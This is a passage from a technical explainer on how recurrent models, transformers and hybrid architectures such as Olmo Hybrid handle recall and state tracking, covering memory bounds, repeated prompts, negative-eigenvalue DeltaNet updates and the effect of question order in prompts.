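when it has read the pairs before the question. This holds for any update rule, any number of layers and any amount of computation. It applies to attention as well, but a KV cache grows with the text and so meets the requirement automatically. *MDN* (2026) mentions an intermediate design, Log-Linear Attention, whose memory grows with the logarithm of the text's length. That is still slower growth than the bound demands for very long lists.

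The minimum is low compared with the memory of actual models. A ten-digit phone number takes about 33 bits, so the Gated DeltaNet layer in the table has enough bits for roughly 266,000 of them. Its lookup is much more limited, because each key has 96 numbers and so each head can hold at most 96 independent keys. Beyond that, entries start to interfere with one another, as in the two-number example. A model may therefore fail at recall long before it runs out of bits, although several heads and layers together can do better than one head.

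### Experiments on copying and lookup

Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, applied the counting argument to copying. They proved that a recurrent model whose memory can take $|\mathcal{S}|$ states copies a random string of $L$ tokens from an alphabet of $D$ with an error rate above

$$1 - \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{D^L}$$

A transformer with two layers can be built to copy very long strings. At each step, it takes the last few tokens it has written, finds where they occurred in the input, and writes the token that followed them there. The method fails only when the same short run of tokens occurs twice in the input.

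They then trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about 100 times fewer examples than the Mamba models. The bound can't explain this difference, since 300 random letters take up only about 1,400 bits, or about 88 16-bit numbers. The transformers had found a method that was easy to learn. One of them became less accurate when the researchers repeated a run of five or more tokens within a string, which suggests that it was looking up runs of about five tokens, much as the constructed model does.

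Jelassi and colleagues gave pretrained Pythia transformers and Mamba models a phone book and asked for one person's number. With 70 or more entries, the smallest transformer (410 million parameters) did better than the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion). Both families had been trained on the same text, and Mamba was slightly better at predicting it. Shuffling a passage's words before asking the models to copy it lowered accuracy in both families, but more in Mamba, and even the largest Mamba model copied no 300-token passage correctly. A small memory can hold more ordinary text than shuffled text because ordinary text is more predictable.

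These comparisons used the first version of Mamba. In *Retrievit*, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and colleagues (2026) trained newer designs of about the same size to find a pair of tokens in a string and reproduce the next three tokens. Larger memories helped both Mamba and Mamba-2, but neither matched a transformer with rotary encodings. A transformer without position numbers needed about as many examples as the Mamba models, so the other transformer's advantage didn't come from attention alone. On strings up to ten times longer than the training strings, Mamba-2 did better than the transformer with rotary encodings, because such encodings often work poorly beyond the training length.

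In another task, the models had to state the position of a given token in a string of 200. The transformer with rotary encodings learned this from about 7 million examples, while Mamba and Mamba-2 hadn't learned it after 20 million. More memory didn't help, so the failure can't be a simple shortage of space. Both Mamba models learned positions near the two ends of the string first and then worked inwards. Pantazopoulos and colleagues found that these models gave neighbouring positions similar output vectors, which lay along a spiral, and suggest that this slowed learning because the task requires telling neighbours apart.

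### Why the smaller set should come first

The lower bound assumes that the model might be asked about anything it has read. If it knows in advance what it will need, it can store much less. Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, made this precise with a problem called set disjointness, in which a reader sees two sets one after the other and has to determine whether they share an element. Their example is:

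- Set A: 7, 11, 1, 17, 16, 4, 6, 9
- Set B: 8, 1, 5, 6

The sets share 1 and 6. A model that reads A first has to store all eight elements, because any of them might appear in B. If it didn't store whether 16 was in A, it would get the answer wrong when B contained only 16. It can then check each element of B as it arrives, without storing it. If B comes first, the model has to store only four elements. If the elements come from 2,048 possible numbers, a set of eight takes about 73 bits and a set of four about 39. The memory needed depends on the size of the first set, so it's better to put the smaller set first.

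Arora and colleagues proved that recall is essentially the same problem, with the stored keys as one set and the keys in the questions as the other. A document usually contains many facts and a question usually concerns only a few, so a model should need less memory when the question comes first. If "When did Galileo move to Florence?" comes before a long article on Galileo, the model needs to keep only one fact, whereas if the question comes afterwards, the model has to keep every fact that someone might ask about.

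In a test of the theory, small models with a recurrent design called Based had to name the element that two sets shared. The models were more accurate when the smaller set came first, and the difference was usually larger for models with less memory. A version without the causal restriction was less sensitive to the order and did better than the causal version when the larger set came first.

### Reading the prompt twice

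Users often can't control the order, or don't know which part of a prompt is the smaller set. Arora and colleagues therefore proposed repeating the whole prompt, so that the model reads the document, the question, the document again and the question again. With the two sets above, the model would read A, B, A, B. During the first reading it only has to keep the four elements of B, and during the second it checks each element of A against them. They proved that the memory needed for $p$ readings is at least proportional to

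$$\frac{\min(|A|, |B|)}{p}$$

and that a variant of Based can solve the problem in two readings with memory proportional to the smaller set. For models built only from gated convolutions, another alternative to attention, they proved that repetition doesn't remove the dependence on the larger set.

They then tried the method on finished language models with six tasks, such as extracting details from medical device documents and answering questions about Wikipedia articles. The models read up to 1,000 tokens once or the same text twice. Arora and colleagues report an average gain of 11.0 points across "16 recurrent LMs" and the six tasks. Some of the average scores were:

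| Model | Read once | Read twice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, 1.3B | 34.7 | 46.5 | 11.8 |
| Based, 1.3B | 40.3 | 51.8 | 11.5 |
| Mamba-2, 2.7B | 48.9 | 58.8 | 9.9 |
| Transformer, 1.3B, 10 billion training tokens | 42.5 | 51.1 | 8.6 |
| Transformer, 1.3B, 50 billion training tokens | 47.8 | 57.8 | 10.0 |

The results cover 16 models, two of them transformers. The average gain of 11.0 points includes the transformers, and the other 14 models gained an average of 11.3. The transformers gained 8.6 and 10.0 points even though a transformer keeps every token in its cache, so most of the improvement can't come from easing a shortage of memory. Repetition can still help a transformer because only the second copy of the document can reflect the question. On these figures, at most about two points of the gain are specific to recurrence, and even that difference is uncertain with only two transformers.

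Repeating the prompt is more practical for recurrent models than for transformers, because a recurrent model's computation only doubles when the prompt's length does. For prompts of 32,768 tokens, Based processed the doubled text in 9.0 milliseconds, while a fast implementation of attention took 107.8 milliseconds to process the text once. Repetition also raised Based's score to 51.8, above the 47.8 of the transformer given the text once, but not above the score of the transformer given it twice.

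### A recurrent model with an encoder

Arora and colleagues also built a model, JRT-RNN, that makes the whole prompt available from the start. It treats the first $M$ tokens as an encoder region and adds a summary of this region to the memory at every position. Leaving out a scaling factor, the output at position $i$ is

$$o_i = \phi(q_i)\left(\sum_{j=1}^{i} \phi(k_j)^\top v_j + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi(k'_j)^\top v'_j\right)$$

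where $\phi$ is a function that makes linear attention behave more like the softmax. The first sum is ordinary linear attention. The second covers the whole encoder region, including tokens after position $i$, and uses its own keys $k'$ and values $v'$. Both sums have the same size, so the model can add them together once it has read the prompt, and it then generates text with no more memory than before. The researchers trained it on next-token prediction in the second half of each text and masked-token prediction in the first half.

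With 360 million parameters, JRT-RNN averaged 42.9 on the recall tasks, compared with 29.2 for Based and 43.4 for a transformer. At 1.3 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, the scores were 49.5, 42.6 and 51.4 respectively. Part of this gain comes from repetition, because the researchers filled the 1,024-token encoder region with two copies of each 512-token document. With ordinary padding instead of the second copy, JRT-RNN would average about 39.2 and 47.5, still well above Based. Changing the objective may also have contributed to the gain. On medical device documents of 2,000 tokens, which don't fit in the encoder region, the larger model scored 55.2, compared with 36.1 for Based and 79.7 for the transformer.

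### Is size the real limit?

If most recall failures came from a shortage of memory, putting the question first should nearly eliminate them, and in small models trained for the task it comes close to doing so. When Jelassi and colleagues put the search term before the string in their lookup task, recurrent models trained on strings of up to 30 tokens solved even much longer ones perfectly. In experiments by Pantazopoulos and colleagues, Mamba-2 also did better on long strings when the search term came first. But when the term occurred several times, the model chose the last occurrence in more than 80% of cases, as it would if its memory overwrote the stored answer at every match.

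Large pretrained models gain much less from this order. In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) gave two Mamba-2 models (8 and 7.3 billion parameters) a name, then a phone book, and then asked for that person's number. The models only had to remember the name until they reached the right entry, and then the ten-digit number, but their accuracy still fell steadily as the phone book got longer. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books. Since the extra word doesn't reduce what the model has to store, memory size can't have been the main obstacle.

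Yarden and colleagues traced the failures to the gate $\Delta_t$. When they copied the gate values for the ten digits from a run with the word "target" into a run without it, accuracy rose almost to the level of the run with the word. Copying in the other direction lowered accuracy to the level of the run without it. Enlarging the gates at the ten digits by a constant factor raised accuracy to nearly 100%, and shrinking them reduced accuracy severely. The memory could therefore hold the number through all the remaining entries if the model wrote it strongly enough.

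The gates don't open at the right time because each gate depends only on the current token's hidden state at that layer. A digit gets a large gate only if its hidden state already reflects that it belongs to the requested person. With the word "target" next to the entry, this information was readable after one or two layers. Without it, the information took nearly ten layers to become fully readable, and the gates reflected it only after several more. Copied gates improved accuracy most in the early to middle layers, some of which came before the model's own gates had adjusted. The problem resembles the late interpretation of "bank" in transformers.

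Yarden and colleagues leave open whether the architecture or the training is responsible. Jelassi and colleagues' results suggest that training is partly responsible, since small recurrent models trained on the task learned to select the right tokens, though the strings they used were much simpler than a phone book. The finding applies only when the query comes first. When it comes last, the model has no information about which entry to write strongly as it processes them, so the lower bound still applies and crowded keys remain a problem.

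### A few attention heads do most of the recall

A transformer also relies on a small number of its attention heads for most recall, according to earlier work that *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) builds on. These heads work in two steps. In a list with entries such as "scallops:50", a gather head collects the name and the number at the line break that ends the entry. An aggregate head then searches the line breaks for the entry that matches the question and fetches its number.

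To find these heads in Llama-3.2-1B, Bick and colleagues switched off each of its 512 heads in turn and measured how much worse the model became at looking up values in a list. They kept the highest-ranking heads, replaced the others with recurrent ones based on Mamba-2, and trained the result to imitate the original model. The scores below are percentages of the original's average:

| Attention heads kept | Knowledge and common sense | Tasks that rely on recall |
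|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101.4% | 49.2% |
| 5 | 100.1% | 88.3% |
| 10 | 101.3% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 101.9% | 95.8% |

Ten heads, or 2% of the total, were therefore enough to restore most of the lost recall, while the tasks on knowledge and common sense didn't need any attention heads. In a Qwen model with 336 heads, keeping ten raised the recall score from 52.1% to 96.4%. The recall average includes the same kind of list lookup that the researchers used to choose the heads, which inflates the result. Without that test, Llama's score still rises from about 66% to 93%. Keeping 128 heads in evenly spaced layers gave between 89.3% and 98.3%, depending on the layers, so the choice of heads mattered more than their number.

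With 20 attention heads in place, Bick and colleagues could also shrink the recurrent memory to an eighth of its size, which lowered the recall score from 95.8% to 90.0%. Shrinking the memory to a sixteenth lowered the score to 81.0%. Both models had fewer than 3 billion parameters, and the researchers don't know whether so few heads would be enough in a larger model.

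## Tracking a changing state, and models that combine recurrence with attention

State tracking differs from recall in that the answer may not appear in the text, so the model has to work it out from a series of changes. For example, a text might describe a ball under the first of five cups and then list 100 swaps without stating where the ball ends up. Attention makes transformers good at recall, but a transformer with a fixed number of layers probably can't track such changes through arbitrarily long texts. A recurrent layer can if its update has the right form, but the updates in many current models don't.

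### Rearranging five items

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, use rearrangements of five items as the standard hard case. Five items can stand in 120 different orders, so there are 120 possible rearrangements. In the S5 task, the model reads a sequence of them and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as the whole sequence. The order of the steps matters, as two swaps applied to A B C D E show:

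| Order of the swaps | After one swap | After both |
|---|---|---|
| Places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5 | C B A D E | C B E D A |
| Places 3 and 5, then 1 and 3 | A B E D C | E B A D C |

Merrill and colleagues found the same structure in a Python program that swaps variables, in a story about five people who trade coins, and in a chess game recorded as pairs of squares. In chess, a sequence of twelve moves can swap two pieces and leave everything else in place. Standard notation also names the piece, which may make the game easier to follow.

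### Why a fixed number of layers falls short

The argument compares transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. A threshold gate switches on if at least a set number of its inputs are on. TC0 is the class of problems that these circuits can solve in a fixed number of stages, with more gates per stage for longer inputs. A transformer layer processes all positions at once, so a fixed number of layers corresponds to a fixed number of stages. Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that TC0 circuits can compute everything such a transformer can, as long as the transformer's numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length.

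The S5 task is one of the hardest problems in a larger class, NC1, where the number of stages may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC0 circuits could solve it at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be identical. The result therefore depends on the widely held conjecture that they differ.

Three cups show why the number of items matters. Number the cups 0, 1 and 2, and let $r$ be the sum of the two numbers in a swap. A ball under cup $x$ then moves to cup $r - x$, counted modulo 3. After $n$ swaps, the ball is under cup

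$$x_n \equiv r_n - r_{n-1} + r_{n-2} - \cdots \pm x_0 \pmod 3$$

A model only has to determine whether each swap is an odd or even number of places from the end, then add up the numbers with the right signs. Both steps are counting, which doesn't depend on order, so a fixed number of stages is enough. Rearrangements of four items also break down into a few such steps. With five items, no such breakdown exists, and Barrington proved in 1989 that this makes the problem as hard as any in NC1.

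The limit concerns all lengths at once and doesn't say at which length a particular model fails. A modest number of layers goes a long way, because the model can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, just as it can combine bits to compute parity, so a list of 1,024 takes ten rounds. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) gives an explicit bound for a related problem, whether a network contains a path between two points. A transformer with $d$ layers can solve it for networks of up to

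$$2^{(d-20)/2}$$

points, so 64 layers are enough for about 4 million, and two more layers double the number. For a model with dozens of layers, then, the complexity limit is a poor explanation for errors on a list of 30 swaps.

Switching to bidirectional attention doesn't remove the limit. A causal mask sets some attention weights to zero, and a TC0 circuit can compute the averages with or without those zeros. The final position can already read every swap under a causal mask, and removing the mask doesn't give it more rounds of computation. Encoders did have an advantage in Chen and colleagues' composition task, but that prompt began with the function to apply last. Swaps are usually listed in the order they happen, so a causal model can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs as it goes.

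Merrill and colleagues also measured how many layers models needed in practice. On a version of the task with 60 of the 120 rearrangements, one classical recurrent layer was enough at every length tested, while transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer. Transformers also needed more layers on a control task in TC0, even though a fixed number of stages is enough for that task in principle. At least some of the difficulty may therefore lie in learning the method.

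Models can make tracking errors in conversation that have little to do with depth. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Fast to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to answer guesses with "higher" or "lower". It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and then "higher" to 70. To answer the last guess consistently, the model needed only its first answer, which was still in the conversation.

### Feeding results back to the first layer

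A model can avoid the depth limit by passing its latest result back to its first layer. Tirosh and colleagues do this in LIFT, a transformer that uses its next-token probabilities to compute a weighted average of token vectors. It feeds this average into the first layer at the next position, along with that position's token. In the S5 task, the probabilities describe the current arrangement, so each position needs to apply only one more rearrangement, however long the sequence is.

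Training such a model normally means finishing one position before starting the next. Tirosh and colleagues avoid this by taking the feedback from a second, finished model, the teacher, which supplies it for all positions in advance. At test time the student uses its own feedback. They trained two-layer models with about 2 million parameters on sequences of up to 16 rearrangements:

| Model | 12 steps | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps |
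|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, eight times the training | 3% | At chance | At chance | At chance |
| LIFT, taught by that transformer | 100% | About half | Fails | Fails |
| LIFT, taught by a recurrent model | Solved | Solved | 96% | 65% |

The transformer solved sequences of up to six steps but performed at chance from about 12 steps, even after 40,000 training steps. The LIFT models trained for only 5,000 steps, not counting their teachers' training. The recurrent teacher was a LIFT model that had trained for 40,000 steps, one position at a time. The experiment shows that parallel training can pass on a recurrent method, but not that the whole process takes less compute. The student of the weaker teacher solved all 12-step sequences, although its teacher almost never did, so the feedback route helped even when the training states came from a model that couldn't do the task.

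LIFT also improved language models with 135 million to 1 billion parameters. They did better than ordinary transformers trained on the same number of tokens, and as well as or better than transformers given extra training to match the total compute. The gains were largest on procedural tasks, such as arithmetic with several numbers.

### Recurrence over depth and over tokens

Researchers also use "recurrent" for models that run the same layers several times, and these models don't necessarily pass anything from one token to the next. Mozer and colleagues separate the possibilities by the direction in which a result travels:

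| Recurrence | Route of a result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Over depth | Through the same layers again, at the same position | Looped transformer |
| Over tokens | Along one layer, from each position to the next | Mamba, DeltaNet |
| Over both | From an upper layer to a lower layer at the next position | Feedback Transformer |

LIFT belongs in the last row. A looped transformer that runs 16 layers four times has the same 64 rounds as an ordinary 64-layer model. Each update of a state still has to happen in a later round than the one before, so the argument by Mozer and colleagues that a model runs out of layers for tracking an evolving state applies here too. Adding loops postpones the problem, and solves it only if the number of loops grows with the length of the text.

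Mozer and colleagues conclude that full state tracking requires sequential computation during training, and that any model that can process the whole context in parallel is limited. But they also recommend a version of DeltaNet that trains in parallel and can track harder states than a transformer can. These statements are compatible if "parallel" means a fixed number of stages. DeltaNet's updates are matrix multiplications, which a computer can combine in pairs, just as it can with rearrangements, so 1,024 updates take about ten rounds. The depth of computation in one recurrent layer can therefore grow with the length of the text, and the model can still train quickly.

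### Why many recurrent layers can't compute parity

Recurrence over tokens isn't enough by itself. The simplest test is parity, the question of whether the number of ones in a string of bits is odd. Each 1 flips the answer and each 0 leaves it alone. With a starting state of $s_0 = 1$, one number of memory is enough:

$$s_t = (1 - 2x_t)\, s_{t-1}$$

Each 0 multiplies the state by 1, and each 1 multiplies it by −1. For the string 1011, the state starts at 1 and becomes −1, −1, 1 and then −1. The final −1 means the string has an odd number of 1s. This works for strings of any length, as long as the factor can reach −1.

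In Mamba, the factor is $e^{A\Delta_t}$ with a negative $A$, so it lies between 0 and 1. On a string of ones, the layer repeats the same update, $s_t = a\,s_{t-1} + b$. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the state goes through 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, approaching 2. Soon the values after odd and even numbers of ones are so close that the computer stores them as the same number. With $a = 1$, the state counts the ones, but the count needs more and more bits as the string grows, and a later layer would have to distinguish odd counts from even counts of any size.

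*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on recurrent layers with a linear update, meaning one without a function such as $\tanh$ around the old memory. An eigenvalue of such an update is the factor by which it stretches or shrinks the memory in a particular direction. If no layer has a negative or complex eigenvalue, a model with finite precision can't compute parity at every length, however many layers it has. Sarrof and colleagues had already shown this for layers such as Mamba, which multiply each number in the memory separately. Grazzi and colleagues extended it to DeltaNet.

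This limit is separate from the one on the S5 task, because parity lies within TC0 and a shallow circuit can compute it. Merrill and colleagues showed that Mamba is also confined to TC0, so it shares the transformer's limit on S5. Mamba scales each number in its state separately, so many updates in a row reduce to products of ordinary numbers, which a shallow circuit can compute. A layer whose updates mix the numbers in a way that depends on the input can go beyond this limit.

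### Turning an average into a swap

DeltaNet's update mixes the stored numbers, and a small change makes it able to swap them. Without the part that writes a new value, the delta rule multiplies the memory by $I - \beta k^\top k$, where $k$ is a key of length 1 and $\beta$ is the write strength. Suppose the memory holds 4 and 9, and the key is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. At full strength, the multiplication gives

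$$\begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 6.5 \\ 6.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the difference between the two items is gone. Doubling $\beta$ lets the eigenvalue for this key fall to −1 and turns the average into a swap:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 9 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 9 \\ 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

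Grazzi and colleagues made this change to DeltaNet and an equivalent one to Mamba, at no extra computational cost. They trained models on sequences of up to 40 tokens and tested them on 40 to 256. On their scale, 0 means guessing and 1 means a perfect score, and each figure is the best of three runs:

| Model | Parity | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Mamba | 0.00 | 0.10 |
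| Mamba, negative factors allowed | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| DeltaNet | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| DeltaNet, negative factors allowed | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Mamba's remaining weakness in arithmetic fits the theory. Counting modulo 3 requires a state that cycles through three values, but multiplying each number in the state by its own factor can only make the state alternate between two.

Rearranging five items can take up to four swaps, each exchanging two items. When the input contained only single swaps, DeltaNet with negative factors learned the five-item task with one layer. With arbitrary rearrangements, none of the models got whole sequences of 30 steps right. Spreading each rearrangement over four tokens let a five-layer DeltaNet handle about 50 rearrangements. *DeltaProduct* (2025) extends DeltaNet by applying several of its updates per token.

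A layer that can represent the solution to a task may still fail to learn it reliably. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained several recurrent models on rearrangements of three items in sequences of 128 steps. Gated DeltaNet with negative factors didn't learn the task. A DeltaProduct variant with two updates per token, which can represent the solution exactly, was nearly perfect up to 256 steps but got worse beyond that. M²RNN, which applies a $\tanh$ at every step, stayed above 99.5% up to 512 steps, as did the older GRU design. The $\tanh$ prevents parallel training over the length of the text, so Mishra and colleagues also tried replacing just one recurrent layer of a hybrid model with M²RNN. This brought most of the benefit on language benchmarks and slowed training by less than 6%.

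### Tracking variables in code

Experiments on rearrangements usually give the model the correct state after every step, which ordinary text doesn't. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore turns the task into transcripts of Python sessions. The commands shuffle five variables, and occasional print statements reveal part of the current state. The models learn by next-token prediction.

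Models with 280 million parameters trained on up to 64 commands, with at most eight between print statements. Unlike a transformer and an unmodified DeltaNet, DeltaNet with negative factors learned to track the variables and continued to do so with 128 commands and 16 between print statements. Siems and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen3 transformer with 600 million parameters. It could follow simple swaps when print statements were frequent, but lost track as they became rarer.

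In the successful model, one head in layer 12 consistently used a write strength near 2, as the swap requires. Forcing this head's write strength back into the ordinary range sharply reduced accuracy, while doing the same to any other head in that layer had no effect. The model was therefore using the mechanism that the theory describes.

Real programs also contain steps whose result the reader can't see, such as a swap that happens only if a random number is below 0.5. The model then has to track probabilities instead of a definite state. Suppose a variable has three possible values and is equally likely to have value 2 or 3. An unseen step changes it to value 1 half of the time, and a later check shows that it isn't 1. The correct probabilities for 2 and 3 are again one half each, but getting there takes a division:

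| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| After the unseen step | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After the check, without division | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| After the check, with division | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A linear update can't divide by a total that depends on its own memory, so it has to store the undivided numbers and leave the division to a later layer. These numbers halve with each repetition, so they are below a millionth after 20 repetitions and eventually round to zero. A non-linear layer can avoid this by rescaling its memory at every step. Siems and colleagues argue this for two natural ways of storing the probabilities, but don't test it on trained models. Frequent print statements that reveal the full state would also prevent the problem, because each one resets the memory.

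### Olmo Hybrid

Attention is good at recall and the right kind of recurrence is good at tracking, so a model might benefit from having both. In *Olmo Hybrid*, published in April 2026, Merrill and colleagues tested this with 7 billion parameters. They started from Olmo 3 7B, a transformer in which three quarters of the layers can attend only to the latest 4,096 tokens. They replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative factors, so that groups of three recurrent layers alternate with single layers of full attention.

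They also proved that a hybrid can do something that neither component can do alone. In a task they call state-based recall, a program contains a long list of bits and five variables that hold positions in the list. It swaps the variables many times and then looks up the bit at the position stored in one of them. For example:

- The list is 0, 1, 1, 0, with positions counted from 0.
- Variable a holds 3 and variable c holds 2.
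- The program swaps a and c, then asks for the bit at position a.

Now a is 2, so the answer is 1. A transformer of fixed depth can't track the variables through many swaps, assuming TC0 and NC1 differ. A recurrent model runs out of memory for the bits if the list is long. A hybrid can track the positions with its recurrent layers and then use attention to look up the bit. It can also look up the bits for all five variables first and track those instead, so the recurrent and attention layers can come in either order.

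Small models trained on the task behaved as predicted. The hybrid stayed almost perfect as the number of swaps and the length of the list grew, while the transformer and the purely recurrent model got worse. Without negative factors, the hybrid scored only 57% at 128 swaps, where guessing the bit at random would score 50%.

The large hybrid model learned faster than Olmo 3. It reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens, and the same prediction loss on web text with 35% fewer. After the main phase of training, which covered about 6 trillion tokens, it scored higher than Olmo 3 on mathematics (27.0 to 23.3) but lower on code (17.1 to 19.6), the area where the theory gives most reason to expect an advantage. After a further training phase, the hybrid was ahead in all five areas of the main test suite, including code (32.9 to 32.1). That phase used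 a somewhat different data mixture and a larger batch size than Olmo 3 7B had, so the architecture may not explain all of the change.

On RULER, a test of long texts, the scores were:

| Model and extension method | 4k tokens | 16k | 32k | 64k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, YaRN | 95.8 | 83.2 | 78.9 | 70.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, YaRN | 92.8 | 90.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |
| Olmo Hybrid, DroPE | 92.2 | 88.4 | 86.2 | 85.0 |

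YaRN adapts rotary position encodings to longer texts, while DroPE removes them after most of the training. Merrill and colleagues expected DroPE to suit a hybrid because its recurrent layers already encode token order. At 64,000 tokens, they report that the hybrid with DroPE scored 14.1 points higher than the transformer, Olmo 3, with YaRN. When both used YaRN, the hybrid led by 6.0 points. They don't give a DroPE result for Olmo 3, so it's unclear how much of the rest of the gain depends on recurrence. The hybrid was slightly worse at 4,000 tokens.

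More tightly controlled runs with up to 1 billion parameters support the gain in training efficiency. Merrill and colleagues fitted the loss of each architecture with

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, $B$ was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and this was the only clear difference between them. If nothing else differed, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. Their own projections range from 1.3 times at 1 billion parameters to 1.9 times at 70 billion, far beyond the sizes they used for the fit.

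It is less clear why better tracking should improve scores on a test of general knowledge. Merrill and colleagues hypothesize that predicting text involves many small, separate tasks, and that a more flexible architecture can learn more of them from the same data. The recurrent layers also replaced limited-range attention, so the large comparison doesn't show how the hybrid would do against a transformer with full attention in every layer.

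### Which tokens each design predicts better

Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, looked for the source of the hybrid's advantage by comparing both 7-billion-parameter models' predictions token by token on the same texts. On average, the hybrid gave the correct token a higher probability, by about 3.9% for content words such as nouns and verbs and 2.4% for function words such as "of" and "the". The hybrid's advantage was still larger for content words after they controlled for word frequency and difficulty.

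Recurrent layers gave a smaller advantage where earlier text largely determined what came next. In prose, code and markup, the advantage was larger for opening brackets than for closing ones. It almost disappeared on long word sequences that had already occurred in the text. Attention can find the earlier occurrence or the opening bracket directly, so recurrent layers add little.

In constructed tests, the hybrid was better at recalling which of two people had a given role and which of two things had a given property. The transformer was better at closing an open bracket or tag at every distance. Li and Merrill suggest that recurrence helps a model keep track of who and what a text is about. But the people and things in these tests don't change after the text introduces them, so the results don't show that the hybrid is better at updating a state. Li and Merrill also note that content words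 leave more room for improvement because there are so many to choose from.

They also compared a transformer, a hybrid and a purely recurrent model, each with 1 billion parameters. Late in training, the transformer and the recurrent model had about the same average loss, but the recurrent model was better at content words that didn't complete a repeated sequence and clearly worse at the last token of repeated five-token sequences. The hybrid did best on those content words and kept most of the transformer's advantage on repeated sequences.

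### Hybrids among current models

Nemotron 3, Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3 are all hybrids. *Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill and colleagues, lists earlier ones, including Nemotron-H, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5.

A hybrid model can't necessarily track state. According to Merrill and colleagues, Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 keep the write strength in the ordinary range, without negative factors. Their recurrent layers save memory on long texts, but on their own they can't compute parity at every length, let alone track five cups as they are swapped.

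## Whether the context comes before or after the question

Causal transformers, recurrent models and most hybrids read a prompt from left to right, so the order of its parts determines which parts can reflect which others. Suppose a prompt contains the passage "The bass swam away", a question about what the bass is, and the options "an instrument" and "a fish". The two orders allow different flows of information:

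| | Context-first | Question-first |
|---|---|---|
| Can the passage's states reflect the question and options? | No | Yes |
| Can the options' states reflect the passage? | Yes | No |
| Can the final position draw on all of it? | Yes | Yes |

With the context first, the model can work out that "a fish" fits the passage as it reads that option, while with the question first it can do so when it reads "swam" in the passage. Each order allows a comparison that the other prevents, so the causal mask alone doesn't determine which is better. In tests of multiple-choice reading, models do much better with the context first.

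### Reading tests with the passage first or last

Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, tested 21 decoder-only models from the LLaMA 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each question had four options, and the model's answer was the option letter to which it gave the highest probability right after the prompt. The average accuracy was:

| Test | Context-first | Question-first |
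|---|---|---|
| LogiQA (logic questions from a civil service exam) | 39.1% | 32.9% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 94.2% | 86.9% |
| RACE-M (middle school reading) | 74.3% | 49.6% |
| RACE-H (high school reading) | 69.5% | 48.8% |
| Average | 69.3% | 54.5% |

Every model did better on average with the context first, and the mean difference was 14.7 points. Ok and Lee attribute the larger differences on the two RACE tests to their longer passages, which average about 195 and 305 tokens, compared with about 70 in the other tests. But the RACE test with the longer passages shows the smaller difference of the two. LogiQA and SciQ also leave less room for a difference, because many of the models score little above the 25% expected from guessing on LogiQA, and a strong model can answer most SciQ questions without the passage.

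Their explanation is that the options can't reflect a passage that comes after them. They write this as

$$I(h_O;\, C \mid Q, O) = 0$$

where $h_O$ stands for the options' hidden states, $C$ for the passage, $Q$ for the question and $O$ for the options. The mutual information $I$ is zero when one thing reveals nothing about another. The final position then has to compare the passage with option states that contain nothing about it. Ok and Lee acknowledge that a good enough model could still do this. The same reasoning gives $I(h_C;\, Q, O \mid C) = 0$ for context-first prompts, so the formula doesn't explain why one closed route costs more than the other.

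They also found that question-first accuracy was almost the same as accuracy without any passage, and concluded that the models barely use a passage in that position. Their other results don't support such a strong conclusion. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.5% with the question first and 66.4% without the passage. On SQuAD 2.0, where models write their own answers, ten models averaged an F1 score (word overlap with the reference answer) of 61.2 with the passage first, 49.5 with the question first and 17.3 with no passage. The models therefore used the passage considerably when it came after the question, though less than when it came before.

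### Unfamiliar format and forgotten options

Ok and Lee tested whether models do worse on question-first prompts because they have seen fewer of them. They reasoned that, if so, instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, should widen the accuracy gap, since its data contain more context-first prompts. They compared nine base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found almost the same gap, 14.7 points before tuning and 14.1 after. Adding five solved question-first examples to the prompt raised question-first accuracy by only 3.1 points on average, with individual results ranging from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 11.1.

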